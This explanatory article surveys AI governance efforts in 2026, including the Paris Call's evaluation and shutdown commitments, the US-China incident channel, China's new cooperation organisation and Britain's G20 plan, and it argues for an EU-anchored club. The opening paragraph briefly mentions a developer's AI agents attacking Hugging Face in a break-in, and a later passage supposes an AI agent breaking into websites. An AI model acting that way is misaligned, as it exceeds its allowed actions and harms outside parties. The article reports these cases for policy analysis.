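On 9 November 2026, six states and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which sets out voluntary duties. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the other companies as Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Hugging Face signed alongside the developer whose agents had attacked it in the July break-in.

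ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the text. Signatories will develop a common framework for evaluating models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. Developers of advanced models promise to let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems and to build in ways to shut them down. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer liability for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

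The repository is the most useful of these for compliance, because outsiders could see which companies had published nothing. Liability could do more, since a developer that expects to pay for damage abroad has a financial reason to prevent it. But the governments have only agreed to clarify the law, and the Call has no announced sanctions.

Britain, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United States, which sent Bessent, also took part in the meeting but were not among the six signatories. The text remained open to others, so these states could join later.

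### The United States and China

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, made a separate arrangement in September. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after President Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese government calls it the AI Dialogue. Apart from the name, the official wordings in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) agree closely. The two sides will exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other.

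When the leaders announced the channel, it had no starting date, and it was unclear which incidents it would cover or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that the channel could be used if an AI agent broke into websites in either country. He says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. US federal guidance on reporting is still voluntary, so the US government might have no reports to share.

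On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this.

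Neither the US nor China has agreed to slow AI development. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said the technology needed careful watching. On the same trip he said that both he and Xi wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited by Mint. His administration opposes strict rules on the grounds that AI will bring large benefits and that a country that holds back may lose its lead to a rival. Vice-president JD Vance made the economic argument in 2025, when he said a new industrial revolution would not happen if inventors could not take risks.

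Xi has been more favourable to international governance. According to the state news agency Xinhua, he asked Trump to work with China to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (cited in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). China may sincerely fear accidents, and it would also benefit if rules slowed the country that is ahead. Such mixed motives are common in arms control and need not prevent an agreement if both sides can check compliance.

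Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought relations between the two countries might not support much more than the September result. Mutual inspection would need far more trust than an incident channel, which needs little because each side wants to know quickly whether an attack is deliberate.

### China's organisation and Britain's plan

China is also building its own institution. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The organization will be based there and aims to keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Its founders include Russia, Brazil, Serbia, ten African states and twelve Asian states, according to Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026).

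Many of these countries have no frontier developer, and the organisation offers them a founding role that Altman's forum did not. They may care more about training and affordable technology than about tests for models they will never build. But the agreement's stated aims are so broad that the organisation could pursue them for years without setting any requirements for frontier developers. If it did write standards, a developer might need approval from two rival systems.

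Britain's plan for a G20 agreement in 2027 could bring the groups together. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has offered the AI Security Institute's expertise and wants to combine safety standards with uses of AI such as treating cancer and dementia. That combination could interest governments that see safety talks as a way to keep technology from them. But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China could block an agreement.

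### A small club or everyone

| Initiative | Who takes part | What they agreed | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris summit declaration, February 2025 | 61 countries, including China and India | Principles for inclusive and sustainable AI | United States, Britain |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | 29 founding states, including China | A new body for cooperation and governance | United States |
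| US-China dialogue, September 2026 | Two states | Talks and an incident channel | Everyone else |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six states and ten companies at signing | Shared evaluations, warnings and shutdown mechanisms | United States, China, Google, Meta |
| British G20 plan, for 2027 | The G20, if its members agree | Nothing yet | Most smaller states |

None of these arrangements both includes the two leading powers and places binding duties on developers. Wide membership has not secured American support, and the smaller Paris Call produced more specific promises but included neither power. Members of a club would act faster and share sensitive information more readily, but Trager and colleagues warn that outsiders may be less willing to follow its rules. They also suggest that a club could set stricter rules for its own members on top of a global minimum.

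A club that wants to use market access as leverage needs a large market from the start, so it needs the EU. Finland, France and the Netherlands signed the Paris Call, but they cannot ban imports by themselves because the EU sets trade policy for its members. The EU would have to change less than most jurisdictions because it already has binding rules for frontier models, and it would gain if other countries adopted similar ones. But it also has a lot to lose from a ban, because European companies depend on American models and the United States could retaliate. Testing individual developers is therefore a more realistic first step for the EU than banning every product from an uncertified state.

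States without frontier developers have a good case for membership even though they have no frontier models to test. A global accident would harm them too, and including their markets would strengthen the incentives to join and comply. In return, they could reasonably ask for votes, training for their regulators and secure access to models. They should also be free to keep using cheap open models that pose no serious danger, because a ban on those would harm them more than any training would help.

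The best starting point is a club that includes the EU, tests developers, publishes its methods and lets any state join on the same terms. The United States and China could use the methods in their own dialogue without accepting the club's authority, and the G20 could endorse them in 2027. The club should wait to ban uncertified states until its members hold enough of the market to make the threat credible.
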